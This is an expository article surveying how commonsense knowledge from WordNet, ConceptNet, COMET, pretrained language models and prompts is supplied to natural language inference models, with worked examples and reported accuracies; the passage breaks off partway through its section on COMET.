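# Supplying commonsense knowledge to entailment models: knowledge graphs, COMET, pretrained language models and retrieved text

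## What is an entailment model, and why does it need knowledge that the text does not state?

Natural language inference (NLI), called recognising textual entailment (RTE) in older papers, is the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. An entailment model is any system that performs this task, such as a small classifier trained on labelled examples or a large language model prompted with both texts. MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, describes the use of such systems in question answering, search, summarisation and the scoring of machine translations. A search engine with a good entailment model could match a query about people demonstrating against free trade to a report of protesters who oppose an agreement on trade barriers, though the two share almost no words.

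Writers leave out what they expect readers to know, so the step from one text to the other often depends on a fact that neither contains. People supply this fact without noticing, but a model needs a source for it. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have tried dictionaries, databases and language models, with mixed results.

### The task and its labels

An NLI problem consists of a premise, which the model must take as true, and a hypothesis, which it must judge given the premise. The usual labels are entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction (the hypothesis is false if the premise is true) and neutral (the premise leaves the matter open). In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski instructed their human raters with examples based on the premise that a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water. This premise entails that she is outside,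 contradicts the claim that she is in her living room, and is neutral on whether she has brown hair.

The three-way scheme goes back at least to FraCaS, a suite of 346 problems from the mid-1990s with the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". The RTE challenges, an annual competition series that began in 2005, used only yes/no answers for the first three years, and the organisers began to encourage three-way answers in 2008. Background knowledge matters more under the three-way scheme. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the premise describes a lady standing among wheat, and the hypothesis is that a person is standing in a field of corn. Under the yes/no scheme, a system with no information about how wheat relates to corn can answer "no" and be right. Under the three-way scheme, it has to choose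 between contradiction and neutral, and without that information it can easily choose wrongly.

### A pair that needs outside knowledge

In *Commonsense on Demand*, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) take a harder case from SNLI, a large dataset of everyday scenes. The premise describes a woman with a green headscarf, a blue shirt and "a very big grin", and the hypothesis is that she has been shot.

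On the wording alone, neutral is a sensible answer. "Woman" occurs in both sentences, but nothing in the premise concerns guns, wounds or health, and there is no negation or pair of opposites to signal a conflict. A human reader also knows that people who have been shot usually look hurt or distressed. The premise describes a broad grin, which is a poor fit with pain, so the reader infers that the woman has probably not been shot and chooses contradiction.

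The sentence that supplies the missing knowledge here is a generalisation with exceptions. Someone who was shot ten years ago may be grinning today, so Jayaweera and her co-authors conclude only that the person is "most likely not shot". Much commonsense knowledge is like this, and a system that applied it as a rule without exceptions would make different mistakes from a system that lacked it.

Many pairs need several such links at once. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a dog jumps for a Frisbee in the snow. To reach the right label, a model must connect the dog to "animal", the jumping to "playing", the Frisbee to "plastic toy", and the snow to being outside and to cold weather.

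### Linguistic, common and commonsense knowledge

Those links are of different kinds. The link between "dog" and "animal" is close to a matter of word meaning, whereas the link between snow and cold is a fact about the world. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, distinguish three kinds of knowledge. Linguistic knowledge covers word meanings, grammar and the structure of discourse. Common knowledge consists of well-known facts that people often state outright, such as that canine distemper is a disease of domestic animals. Commonsense knowledge is what nearly everyone takes for granted and so seldom states. Their example, taken from Davis and Marcus, is a six-foot person holding a two-foot person in his arms. Anyone told that the two are father and son knows that the taller one is the father.

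Their survey emphasizes two areas of commonsense. One is intuitive physics, such as knowing that a dropped glass of water may shatter and will almost certainly wet the floor. The other is intuitive psychology, such as knowing that whoever dropped it probably did so by accident and will be annoyed or embarrassed. The grin pair depends on intuitive psychology.

When supplying knowledge to a model, it is useful to distinguish what people write down from what they don't. An encyclopaedia is likely to contain facts about canine distemper. But hardly anyone has a reason to write that gunshot victims do not smile at the camera, so a search for that sentence may well find nothing. Storks and colleagues add that common knowledge varies with region and culture, while commonsense should be roughly the same for everyone.

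In practice, linguistic knowledge, world knowledge and common sense overlap. Chen and colleagues treat the relation between "wheat" and "corn" as lexical, and therefore linguistic, because both words fall under the same broader term. But the contradiction also depends on the assumptions that a field normally grows one crop and that both sentences describe the same scene, neither of which is found in a dictionary. GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, and its Arabic counterpart ALUE put world knowledge and common sense in a single diagnostic category. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) gives one example of common sense from these tests, in which "everyone was shocked that" something happened contradicts "everyone expected that" it would. A linguist might reasonably attribute that contradiction to the meaning of "shocked". The survey also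 reports that the builders of such diagnostics think most examples involve some background knowledge, so the category includes only those where it is conspicuous.

Even a recorded fact may not be in a form a system can use. In *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, a working note from 2010, Clark (2018) examined about 20 pairs that require world knowledge, most of which his team's system had got wrong. He looked for the knowledge that would justify each inference, mainly in the definitions of WordNet, an electronic dictionary that links words by meaning. He had to assume that someone had translated those definitions fully and correctly into logical rules, which he says nobody had done.

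### Why the standard is a typical reader

In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every situation in which the premise is true. NLI does not use this standard. MacCartney gives the example of a poll in which several airlines saw their costs grow more than expected. Most people would accept that some of the companies in the poll reported cost increases, but this does not strictly follow, since a company's costs can rise without the company reporting it.

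Korman, Mack and colleagues show in *Defining Textual Entailment* (2018) that strict consequence is too narrow in some cases and too broad in others. It excludes the inference from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could come to belong to another country, and then the first sentence could be true and the second false. It is too broad because a self-contradictory premise strictly implies every sentence, and a handful of mathematical axioms strictly implies theorems that no reader could be expected to infer from them.

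In 2005, Johan Bos and Katja Markert applied a formal proof system to the first RTE test set. It found proofs for fewer than 4% of the problems, and a quarter of those proofs were incorrect. MacCartney, who reports the result, attributes this partly to missing background knowledge, because many proofs cannot be completed without axioms about the world, and it was unclear where to get them.

Ido Dagan and colleagues, who set up the RTE challenges, proposed an informal test. A premise entails a hypothesis if a person with an ordinary command of the language and common background knowledge would typically conclude from the premise that the hypothesis is most likely true. They called this definition "clearly not mature yet", but later datasets largely adopted it.

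Korman and colleagues accept the approach but change the wording. If Charles is enjoying a relaxing bath, it follows that he has no morbid fear of bathing, but most readers would not think of this. The definition should therefore depend on what a reader would be justified in inferring, not on what the reader actually infers. They also drop the reference to probability, because if John has bought one ticket in a million-ticket raffle, he has most probably lost, yet "John lost the raffle" is not entailed. Under their definition, the reader must be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, not just that it is probably true.

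That last repair does not clearly settle the label for the grin pair. It is unclear whether a reader is justified in concluding that the woman has not been shot, or only that it is very unlikely. Annotators who follow the looser wording will lean towards contradiction, but a strict reader could choose neutral.

Under the typical-reader standard, extra text can also cancel an entailment, which never happens in classical logic. In the children's book *The Giving Tree*, the sentence "And the tree was happy" entails that the tree was happy, until the reader reaches the next sentence, "But not really." Background statements that a system places beside a premise can cancel an entailment in the same way, so supplying knowledge is not always harmless.

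### How much background may a system assume?

The phrase "common background knowledge" does not limit how much world knowledge an inference may use. Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected almost at once, arguing in 2005 that the definition had to set a limit. They also wanted annotators to separate entailment from implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without stating it. For example, "Most of the passengers survived" suggests that some died, but it would still be true if all had survived.

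In his 2006 reply, according to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, Christopher Manning opposed rules about which inferences are permissible, wanted a task that untrained annotators would find natural, and argued that the field should model the inferences people make in practical settings, including implicatures. The abstract of a talk he gave that April, *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), describes systems that draw conclusions as a human would, "bringing to bear any necessary common sense knowledge".

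Without a boundary on what knowledge is allowed, a wrong answer may mean that the model reasoned badly, that it lacked a fact, or that it was trained on a different standard of common knowledge from the annotator's, and the label is not enough to tell which. But a strict boundary would exclude many of the inferences that make the task useful. The field never formally settled the question, but by 2019 it had clearly moved toward Manning's position, and annotators for the largest datasets received light instructions and no list of permitted knowledge.

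Korman and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to define entailment relative to a group of readers. It seems to have been used less than it deserves. "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO₄·7H₂O is green" for chemists but not for most other people. For New Zealanders, being from Tauranga entails being from New Zealand, because they will know where Tauranga is. How much background knowledge a system should have then depends on whom it serves, and too much can be a fault.

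Readers who rely on their own judgment also disagree. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the hypothesis was. After removing unreliable raters and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 judgments each. They then tested whether one bell curve or a mixture of several better predicted held-out judgments. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster, suggesting two readings rather than careless rating. In a separate, exploratory experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context, with a variance in ratings of 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer passages are more tiring to judge, which may account for some of the increase.

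Their majority verdict matched the published label for 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of those from MultiNLI, a companion dataset. MacCartney cites much higher agreement, 91–96%, among judges of the RTE problems. The figures are not directly comparable, because those judges chose between yes and no, while Pavlick and Kwiatkowski divided a continuous scale into three categories. Still, a second panel might have changed many of the labels, which matters when a new source of knowledge raises accuracy by only a point or so.

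### The datasets

The premises in SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, are image captions, and crowdworkers wrote and judged the hypotheses. Its extension e-SNLI adds a written explanation of each label. MultiNLI uses the same procedure with premises from many genres, including letters, fiction and telephone conversations. ANLI, or Adversarial NLI, has longer premises of several sentences, and its annotators tested their hypotheses on a model as they wrote, to find examples it got wrong. In SciTail, the hypotheses are statements made from school science questions and their answers, and the premises are sentences from the web. It has only two labels, entailment and neutral.

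Unlike standard NLI, abductive NLI gives a model two observations and asks it to choose the likelier of two explanations for how the first led to the second. If the kitchen was tidy in the morning and flour covered the floor by noon, a child baking is a better explanation than a power cut. Neither explanation strictly follows from the observations, so the choice depends almost entirely on commonsense. Models can also score highly on several NLI datasets by using accidental patterns in the wording, so a high score is not clear evidence of knowledge.

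### Where the knowledge can come from

A system can look up facts in a knowledge graph, a database of triples such as (dog, IsA, animal). It can generate them with COMET, a language model further trained on such a graph. It can also have a large language model write a background statement for the specific premise and hypothesis, search a text collection for relevant passages, or rely on the knowledge already stored in a pretrained language model's weights.

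A pretrained language model counts as an external source of knowledge, even when the same model also does the reasoning, because "external" here means outside the labelled training examples. Chen and colleagues were questioning the assumption that a model can learn all the knowledge it needs from those examples. If "wheat" and "corn" never appear together in a labelled pair, a classifier trained only on such pairs has no way to learn how they are related. A pretrained language model is first trained on a large amount of general text, so whatever it learned there about crops or gunshot wounds comes from outside both the pair and the NLI training data. Schuff and colleagues accordingly compare the language model GPT-2, as a source of knowledge, with COMET and with word representations from ConceptNet, a commonsense knowledge graph.

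An experimenter can disconnect a knowledge graph, run the model again and measure how much worse it does, but can't do the same with knowledge stored in the model's weights. Even the plain baseline in the COMET comparison used BERT, another pretrained language model, to represent the sentences. The experimenters were therefore measuring what COMET adds to a model that already has a good deal of stored knowledge.

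## How is a knowledge graph built into an entailment model, and when does it help?

A knowledge graph stores words and named relations, while a neural entailment model computes with vectors. To combine them, a designer has to choose the triples relevant to a given premise and hypothesis, convert them into vectors, and find a useful place in the model to add them. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tried many combinations of these choices. The gain on standard test sets was usually about a point or less. Gains were larger when labelled training data were scarce or when the label depended on how one word relates to another.

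### WordNet and ConceptNet

WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms and links the sets by a small number of relations. The most important is hypernymy, which connects a word to a broader term, as from "dog" to "canid". ConceptNet is larger and less strictly structured, and much of it comes from crowdsourcing. Besides IsA and Antonym, it has relations such as UsedFor, Causes and AtLocation, and a catch-all called RelatedTo.

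*Improving Natural Language Inference Using External Knowledge in the Science Questions Domain* (Wang, Kapanipathi and colleagues, 2018) reports about 117,000 facts in WordNet and 3.15 million in ConceptNet. DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia's infoboxes, has 33 million, but most are facts like Barack Obama being married to Michelle Obama, which few NLI pairs need. Wang and colleagues consider WordNet's linguistic relations more reliable than ConceptNet's.

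They also tried all three graphs on the development set of SciTail, the science-question dataset. An early version of their system scored 88.6% with ConceptNet, 87.6% with WordNet and 87.3% with DBpedia. Their text model alone scored 88.5%, so WordNet and DBpedia made it slightly worse and ConceptNet made no real difference. A graph can contain relevant facts and still not help, and much depends on how the facts are fed into the model.

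### KIM, step by step

The Knowledge-based Inference Model (KIM) of Chen and colleagues is a clear example of building a knowledge graph into an entailment model. It extends ESIM, a strong 2017 entailment model whose only outside knowledge is pretrained word vectors. For each pair of a premise word and a hypothesis word, KIM looks up five features in WordNet.

| Feature | Value | Example | Word pairs covered |
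|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 1 if WordNet puts both words in one synonym set | felicitous, good | 237,937 |
| Antonymy | 1 if the words are opposites | wet, dry | 6,617 |
| Hypernymy | 1 − n/8 if the second word is a broader term n steps up | dog, canid: 0.875 | 753,086 |
| Hyponymy | the same in the other direction | canid, dog: 0.875 | 753,086 |
| Co-hyponymy | 1 if the words share a broader term but are not synonyms | dog, wolf | 3,674,700 |

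The five numbers form a vector, r_ij, for the i-th word of the premise and the j-th word of the hypothesis. "Wheat" and "corn" both fall under "cereal", so their vector has a 1 for co-hyponymy and zeros elsewhere. WordNet does not store co-hyponymy as a link, so Chen and colleagues derived it from shared broader terms. Including it consistently improved their models during development.

Before a model can compare words, it has to decide which words to compare. ESIM reads each sentence with a recurrent network, which gives every word a vector that reflects its context. It then scores each cross-sentence pair by multiplying the two vectors together. KIM adds a bonus to that score:

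e_ij = a_i · b_j + λ · 1(r_ij)

Here a_i and b_j are the vectors of the two words. The term 1(r_ij) equals 1 if any of the five features is non-zero, and 0 otherwise. The size of the bonus, λ, is a fixed number that Chen and colleagues chose by trying several values on the development set. The model then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to one:

α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

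Suppose that "wheat" scores 1.0 with "corn" and 2.0 with another word, such as "standing", ignoring the rest of the hypothesis. Without WordNet, the share of attention on "corn" is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(2)), or 0.27, so the model mostly compares "wheat" with the wrong word. The bonus raises the score of "corn" but not that of "standing", which shifts attention toward "corn". The size of the shift depends on λ, and the best λ depended on the amount of training data.

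| Share of SNLI training data | Best λ | Attention on "corn" in this example |
|---|---|---|
| (no WordNet) | – | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4% | 2 | 0.73 |
| 0.8% | 20 | nearly 1 |

A network trained on half a million labelled pairs learns most alignments from the data and needs only slight guidance from WordNet. If it has only a few thousand pairs, it performs best when WordNet almost entirely determines the alignments.

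The bonus is the same for synonyms as for antonyms, so it affects which words the model compares but not the result of the comparison. The type of relation enters at the next stage. For each premise word, ESIM builds a comparison vector from the word's own vector, the attention-weighted average of the hypothesis words, and the difference and product of the two. KIM appends the attention-weighted average of the relation features, Σ_j α_ij r_ij. If "standing" has no WordNet relation to "wheat", the co-hyponymy entry in this average for "wheat" is 0.31 when λ is 0.2 and close to 1 when λ is 20.

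A second recurrent network processes the comparison vectors, and the model condenses that network's output into a fixed-length summary for the final classifier. KIM uses the WordNet features again in this condensing step, giving more weight to words that are related to a word in the other sentence.

KIM's classifier learns from the SNLI labels that co-hyponyms usually contradict each other; this rule isn't built into the model. The classifier can apply it to "wheat" and "corn" even if those words never appear together in a training pair, because many other co-hyponyms do. On SNLI's version of the wheat pair, ESIM predicted "entailment" and KIM predicted "contradiction", which is the published label. The same happened with a pair in which a girl flips an omelet in the premise and cooks pancakes in the hypothesis. Some co-hyponyms are compatible, however. "Singer" and "guitarist" share the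 broader term "musician", and one person can be both.

### Where KIM gained and where it lost

With all the training data, KIM raised accuracy on SNLI from 88.0% to 88.6%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about 60 pairs in a test set of nearly 10,000. On MultiNLI, accuracy rose 0.4 points on genres seen in training and 0.6 points on unseen genres.

WordNet helps more when labelled data are scarce. Trained on 0.8% of SNLI, about 4,000 pairs, ESIM scored 62.4% and KIM 72.6%. Chen and colleagues also tested each use of WordNet on its own at this size. The attention bonus brought accuracy to 66.6%, the relation features in the comparison step to 70.3%, and the weighted summary to 63.4%. With 4% of the data or more, only the features in the comparison step still made a significant difference. The graph therefore mainly contributes the type of relation between two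 words, while the network can learn the alignment from examples.

Adding ten more WordNet relations, including part and whole, did not improve results. Neither did adding relation vectors trained with TransE, a method that places words and relations in a common space so that adding a relation's vector to a word's vector gives a point near the related word. Chen and colleagues suspect that these vectors did not help because TransE was not designed for inference and does not represent co-hyponymy.

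KIM's most striking result is on a test set, called BreakingNLI in some papers, that Max Glockner, Vered Shwartz and Yoav Goldberg published in 2018. They took premises from the SNLI training set and made each hypothesis by replacing a single word in the premise. People find these pairs easier than ordinary SNLI pairs, but ESIM's accuracy fell to 65.6%, while KIM's was 83.5%.

| Category | ESIM (%) | KIM (%) | Change (points) | Pairs |
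|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 31.2 | 79.8 | +48.6 | 109 |
| Countries | 25.4 | 70.8 | +45.4 | 613 |
| Nationalities | 35.9 | 73.5 | +37.6 | 755 |
| Ordinals | 21.0 | 56.6 | +35.6 | 663 |
| Drinks | 63.7 | 96.6 | +32.9 | 731 |
| Numbers (cardinals) | 75.5 | 93.4 | +17.9 | 759 |
| Antonyms | 70.4 | 86.5 | +16.1 | 1,147 |
| Colours | 96.1 | 98.3 | +2.2 | 699 |
| Planets | 3.3 | 5.0 | +1.7 | 60 |
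| Synonyms | 99.7 | 92.1 | −7.6 | 894 |

ESIM appears to answer "entailment" whenever two sentences are nearly identical, which gives it an almost perfect score on synonyms and a very low one on planets. KIM does this less often, but gets about 68 fewer synonym pairs right than ESIM. A plausible reason is that WordNet draws fine distinctions. It often puts words that most people would treat as synonyms in neighbouring sets under the same broader term. KIM then marks them as co-hyponyms, the feature it has learned to associate with contradiction. On planets, KIM gets three answers right and ESIM gets two, so any benefit KIM gets from WordNet on drinks and vegetables does not carry over here.

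This test set also suits WordNet unusually well. Kapanipathi, Thost and colleagues (2019) point out in *Infusing Knowledge into the Textual Entailment Task Using Graph Convolutional Networks* that Glockner and his co-authors drew their word lists from online resources for learners of English, which cover the kind of vocabulary relation that WordNet records. The result is good evidence that KIM can use a relation when the graph contains it and the label depends on it, but little evidence of how KIM handles pairs that need another kind of knowledge. When Wang and colleagues added KIM's five features to a different text model and tested it on SciTail, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 84.3%.

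### From word pairs to subgraphs

KIM can only relate words that occur in the two sentences. The path from "piano" to "music" may include concepts that appear in neither sentence, such as playing the piano. Several teams tried to add these concepts, and their main difficulty was having too many candidates.

Wang and colleagues matched the words of each SciTail pair to ConceptNet and built three kinds of subgraph. The smallest contained only the concepts mentioned in the text, on average 9 for a premise and 6 for a hypothesis. Adding every direct neighbour raised the averages to 369 and 312. The third kind added a neighbour only if it lay on a path between two mentioned concepts, which gave averages of 23 and 15. A classifier given only the graphs scored 72.3% with the smallest, 68.2% with all neighbours and 71.7% with only the neighbours on paths.

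ConSeqNet therefore uses only the concepts mentioned in the text. It arranges their ConceptNet vectors in sentence order, passes them through the same kind of matching network that handles the words, and combines the two results to make the final decision. It scored 85.2% on the SciTail test set, a point above the text model. The network receives no individual triples, so ConceptNet can contribute only through the concept vectors.

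Wang and colleagues argued that the graph holds information the text model lacks, and to support this they calculated how often at least one of the two models was right. With all neighbours included, this was 93.1% on the development set, against 88.5% for text alone, so the graph model was right on about 40% of the text model's errors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because SciTail has only two labels and random guessing would be right on about half of those errors.

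Kapanipathi and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Wang's, kept the neighbours but filtered them. In ConceptNet the concept "girl" alone has over 1,000 direct neighbours. Their system, KES, ranks them by Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google used to rank web pages:

R′ = (1 − α) · A · R + α · p

The score R of a concept is the share of time a random walker would spend there. The walker moves along the edges of the graph (A) and, with probability α at each step, jumps back to one of the concepts in the two sentences (p). A neighbour of "girl" that connects to nothing else in the text receives about a thousandth of the walker's moves out of "girl", while one that also connects to "playground" is visited more often. KES drops concepts that score below a threshold. For an SNLI pair, the loosest threshold added about 20 concepts to those in the text, and the strictest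 added about 3.

A graph convolutional network then encodes what is left. It replaces each concept's vector with a weighted sum of that vector and its neighbours' vectors, so that the vector for "dog" takes on some of the vector for "animal", and then sums the results into one vector for the whole subgraph. The design allows separate weights for each type of relation, but in the published experiments Kapanipathi and colleagues used a single set for all ConceptNet edges, so this step treated an Antonym edge like a Synonym edge. Given how much KIM gained from the type of relation, this may have hurt performance considerably.

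They added the graph component to four text models. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the graph.

| Text model | SciTail | MultiNLI | SNLI | Glockner set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| match-LSTM | 82.5 → 82.2 | 71.3 → 71.7 | 83.6 → 83.9 | 65.1 → 78.7 |
| match-LSTM with BERT vectors | 89.1 → 90.7 | 78.0 → 76.7 | 85.8 → 86.0 | 59.4 → 77.6 |
| HBMP | 81.4 → 83.5 | 69.3 → 68.4 | 84.6 → 83.8 | 60.3 → 63.6 |
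| Decomposable attention | 76.6 → 72.4 | 64.9 → 71.9 | 79.3 → 85.6 | 51.3 → 59.8 |

Every model improved on the Glockner set, two of them by a wide margin. On the other datasets, small losses were as common as small gains, except for decomposable attention, the weakest text model, which gained six or seven points on two datasets and lost four on SciTail. Kapanipathi and colleagues link that loss to the many words shared by SciTail premises and hypotheses. They suggest that HBMP gained little on the Glockner set because the 14,000 numbers in its text vector outweigh the 900 from the graph.

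A third way to choose the subgraph is by grammar. Wang, Li and Zeng (2020), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Natural Language Inference Based on Knowledge Graphs*, extract the subject, verb and main object of each sentence and search a graph for paths between the two subjects, the two verbs and the two objects, such as the path from "piano" through "playing piano" to "music". Their model, KGNLI, encodes up to ten such paths per sentence pair as if they were sentences and averages the results. It scored 88.9% on SNLI and 84.3% on SciTail. The SciTail score is far above the 70.6% they list for ESIM, but about the same as the 84.2% that Wang, Kapanipathi and colleagues got from text alone with a better baseline.

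On the Glockner set, KGNLI reached only 67.1% accuracy, barely more than ESIM. The reason is clear from a pair in which a man rides a bicycle up a brick wall in one sentence and a cement wall in the other. The subject, verb and object are "man", "ride" and "bicycle" both times, so the paths don't cover the difference between brick and cement. When Wang, Li and Zeng gave the model the two differing words instead, with the same graph, accuracy rose to 84.1%. Finding the right words is trivial in a test set where exactly one word changes, but it is a large part of the problem in ordinary text, and they name it as the task for future work.

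### Adding a graph to BERT

BERT's pretraining on books and Wikipedia left less for a knowledge graph to add. Kapanipathi and colleagues had fed BERT's word vectors into an older network, but researchers who fine-tuned BERT itself on SNLI found the Glockner set much less difficult. *Unsupervised Pre-training with Structured Knowledge for Improving Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) lists plain BERT at 94.7% on that set, 11 points above KIM, which uses WordNet features. Evidently BERT had already learned most of these word relations from text.

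Yang and colleagues then put the same five features into BERT. One of their three methods averages the features for each word pair and uses the result to scale up the attention that BERT already gives the pair. For "wheat" and "corn" the average is 0.2, so the attention grows by a fifth. This method can only strengthen an existing alignment, whereas KIM's bonus can create a new one. Using all three methods with WordNet raised accuracy to 95.3% on the Glockner set and from 90.6% to 90.9% on SNLI. The gain over BERT was larger with little training data, as it had been for KIM. The enriched model got some sentence pairs right that BERT got wrong, such as those that replace "guitar" with "banjo" or "wine" with "vodka".

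Adding ConceptNet raised scores by 0.2 points or less. But Yang and colleagues had first converted ConceptNet to KIM's five features, discarding UsedFor, Causes and every other relation that WordNet lacks. The converted data included about 600,000 synonym pairs but only 3,396 pairs under DistinctFrom, ConceptNet's nearest equivalent to co-hyponymy. WordNet yields 3.7 million co-hyponym pairs. A model using only ConceptNet would therefore have had plenty of support for entailment but very little for contradiction.

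A model can also take in triples as text. ExBERT (Gajbhiye, Al Moubayed and Bradley, 2021) collects every triple whose first element contains a word from the premise or hypothesis, and rewrites each one as a short sentence such as "public speaking is a speaking". It encodes these sentences with BERT, compares them with every sequence of two, three and four words in the text and with the whole text, and keeps the closest match each time. An attention layer then weights the selected sentences, and a learned mixture sets how much they count relative to the original pair. Because ExBERT ranks the sentences using BERT's vectors, it takes context into account, whereas KIM looks up each word in isolation.

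ExBERT reached 91.5% on SNLI, compared with published results of 90.5% to 90.8% for BERT of the same size. On SciTail it reached 95.2% with ConceptNet, compared with 92.5% for BERT. It reached 95.9% with the Aristo Tuple graph, which has under a tenth as many facts as ConceptNet, all of them about science. Accuracy on SNLI peaked at 11 triples and then declined. On SciTail the best number was 15 with ConceptNet but only 7 with the science graph, apparently because a small graph on the right subject has fewer irrelevant facts to filter out than a large general one.

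Another approach is to work out what each relation implies for the label. Bauer, Deng and Bansal (2021), in *ERNIE-NLI*, began by reading 40 of BERT's mistakes from each MultiNLI genre. In every genre, at least half of these examples required outside knowledge, such as knowing that "Golden years" means retirement. ConceptNet and a paraphrase database together covered at least 70% of the concepts in them. An earlier model, ERNIE, had combined BERT with a knowledge graph, but its vectors described named entities and it had not improved on BERT at NLI.

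Bauer and colleagues sorted all relations into two classes, positive or negative for entailment. Antonym and DistinctFrom are negative, while IsA, Synonym and nearly all the others are positive. They trained a BERT-based classifier to predict the class of a word pair, and passed its internal vectors to ERNIE in place of the entity vectors. Since the classifier can produce a vector for any two words, the method also works for pairs missing from the graph.

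The best version scored 84.18% on MultiNLI, compared with 83.42% for ERNIE. Plain BERT scored 83.90% in the paper's own run, so the advantage over a model with no graph is about 0.3 points. With mostly positive relations, accuracy rose by 2.6 points on entailment pairs and fell by 0.6 on contradictions. With equal numbers of positive and negative relations, drawn partly from WordNet, it rose by 0.6 on contradictions and 1.5 on neutral pairs, and fell by 0.8 on entailments. These changes come partly from useful knowledge and partly from a shift in the model's default answer. The division into positive and negative relations is also crude. NotCapableOf counts as positive, and so does RelatedTo, under which "sugar" and "cream" support entailment.

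The CONT model of Schuff and colleagues does not use relation types. It builds on two rules that Tao Li and Vivek Srikumar proposed in 2019 for changing a model's attention directly. Under the first rule, the model must align two words if ConceptNet relates them. The second applies only if the model already tended to align them. Schuff and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with a degree of relatedness, the similarity between the two words' vectors in Numberbatch, a set of word vectors based on ConceptNet. This is meant to capture connections several steps apart, such as that between "playground" and "playroom", one usually outdoors and the other indoors. But similarity does not distinguish a synonym from an opposite, so CONT supplies the part of KIM's mechanism that mattered least once training data were plentiful. On e-SNLI, its label accuracy was level with the baseline's.

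### Relations in a prompt

A large language model can take an entailment problem as a prompt, so a triple can be written beside the premise and hypothesis without needing an encoder. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2025) tested this with six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Phi-3 families, all released in 2024 and small enough to run on a single graphics card.

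Adding ConceptNet relations to the prompt as plain triples barely changed accuracy on a diagnostic set of 1,104 pairs labelled "entailment" or "not entailment". Llama3.2 scored 59.98% without the relations and 59.78% with them, while phi3:medium scored 76.81% and 77.26%. Always answering "not entailment" would score 58.33%, so llama3.2 had plenty of room to improve, but the relations did not help it.

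Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez suspected that the models could not interpret the relations, and sorted them into four groups by their bearing on entailment. The first contains cases where the hypothesis uses a broader or equivalent term, which is compatible with entailment. The second contains opposites and alternatives, the third contains cases where the hypothesis is more specific, and the fourth contains items in the hypothesis that have no known relation to the premise. Where ConceptNet has no direct link, the system tries to build one by chaining, so that "Stockholm is part of Sweden" and a link from Sweden to Europe give "Stockholm is part of Europe". A chain counts in favour of entailment only if it keeps a consistent direction. The chain from "dog" to "cat" goes up to the broader term "animal" and back down, so the system groups that pair with the opposites and alternatives.

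The results still contain noise. In the paper's worked example, the premise is that an old man in a long-sleeved white shirt walks to work, and in the hypothesis he jogs in shorts and a t-shirt. The system correctly lists walking as distinct from jogging, but it also lists "long-sleeve white shirt is a t-shirt" among the relations that favour entailment.

Putting all the groups in one prompt raised llama3.2 to 61.50%. The full system instead prompts the model four times, once with each group, and combines the four answers with a decision tree. This raised llama3.2 to 63.49% and phi3:medium to 77.89%. On SNLI, the full system raised llama3.1 from 63.1% to 74.7%, but phi3:medium, which already scored 87.4%, did not improve significantly.

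It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from ConceptNet, because the decision tree learns from labelled pairs and the baseline gets none. On SICK, the dataset for which Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez show the comparison, an untrained majority vote over the same four answers did about as well as the baseline or worse. They argue that the tree could find no pattern unless the groups supplied consistent information. But the tree could also learn which errors the model tends to make. Without help, llama3.2 was better at recognising entailment than its absence, and almost all the improvement on the diagnostic set was in recognising its absence. A tree that had only learned to give less weight to the answer "entailment" would produce a similar result. Training the same tree on answers to four differently worded prompts that contain no relations would separate the two explanations.

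The full system also introduced errors. On the diagnostic set, it corrected 26.2% of llama3.2's errors (roughly 116 pairs) but made 11.5% of its correct answers wrong (roughly 76 pairs). For phi3:medium, it corrected 14.5% of the errors and made 3.0% of the correct answers wrong.

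## What does COMET add to a fixed knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph can't help with a word or event that it does not contain, and no graph covers all everyday events. COMET (short for "commonsense transformer") is a language model that fills such gaps by generating new entries. Given a subject and a relation, it writes an object, even if the subject appears nowhere in its training data. This extends coverage well beyond the original graph but introduces more errors. The designer of an entailment model must also still find the few statements that matter for a given sentence pair, as with ConceptNet's huge subgraphs.

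### How COMET learns from a graph

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, started with GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which had already learned to predict the next word of ordinary text. They continued its training on triples from a knowledge graph, written out as subject, relation and object. For the ConceptNet triple (take a nap, Causes, have energy), the model reads "take a nap causes" and has to produce "have energy". The loss, which training tries to reduce, counts only the words of the object:

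loss = − Σ log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_t−1)

Here x_t is a word of the object, and the words before it include the subject and the relation. If the model gives "have" a probability of 0.5 and then "energy" a probability of 0.4, the loss is −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.4), or about 1.6.

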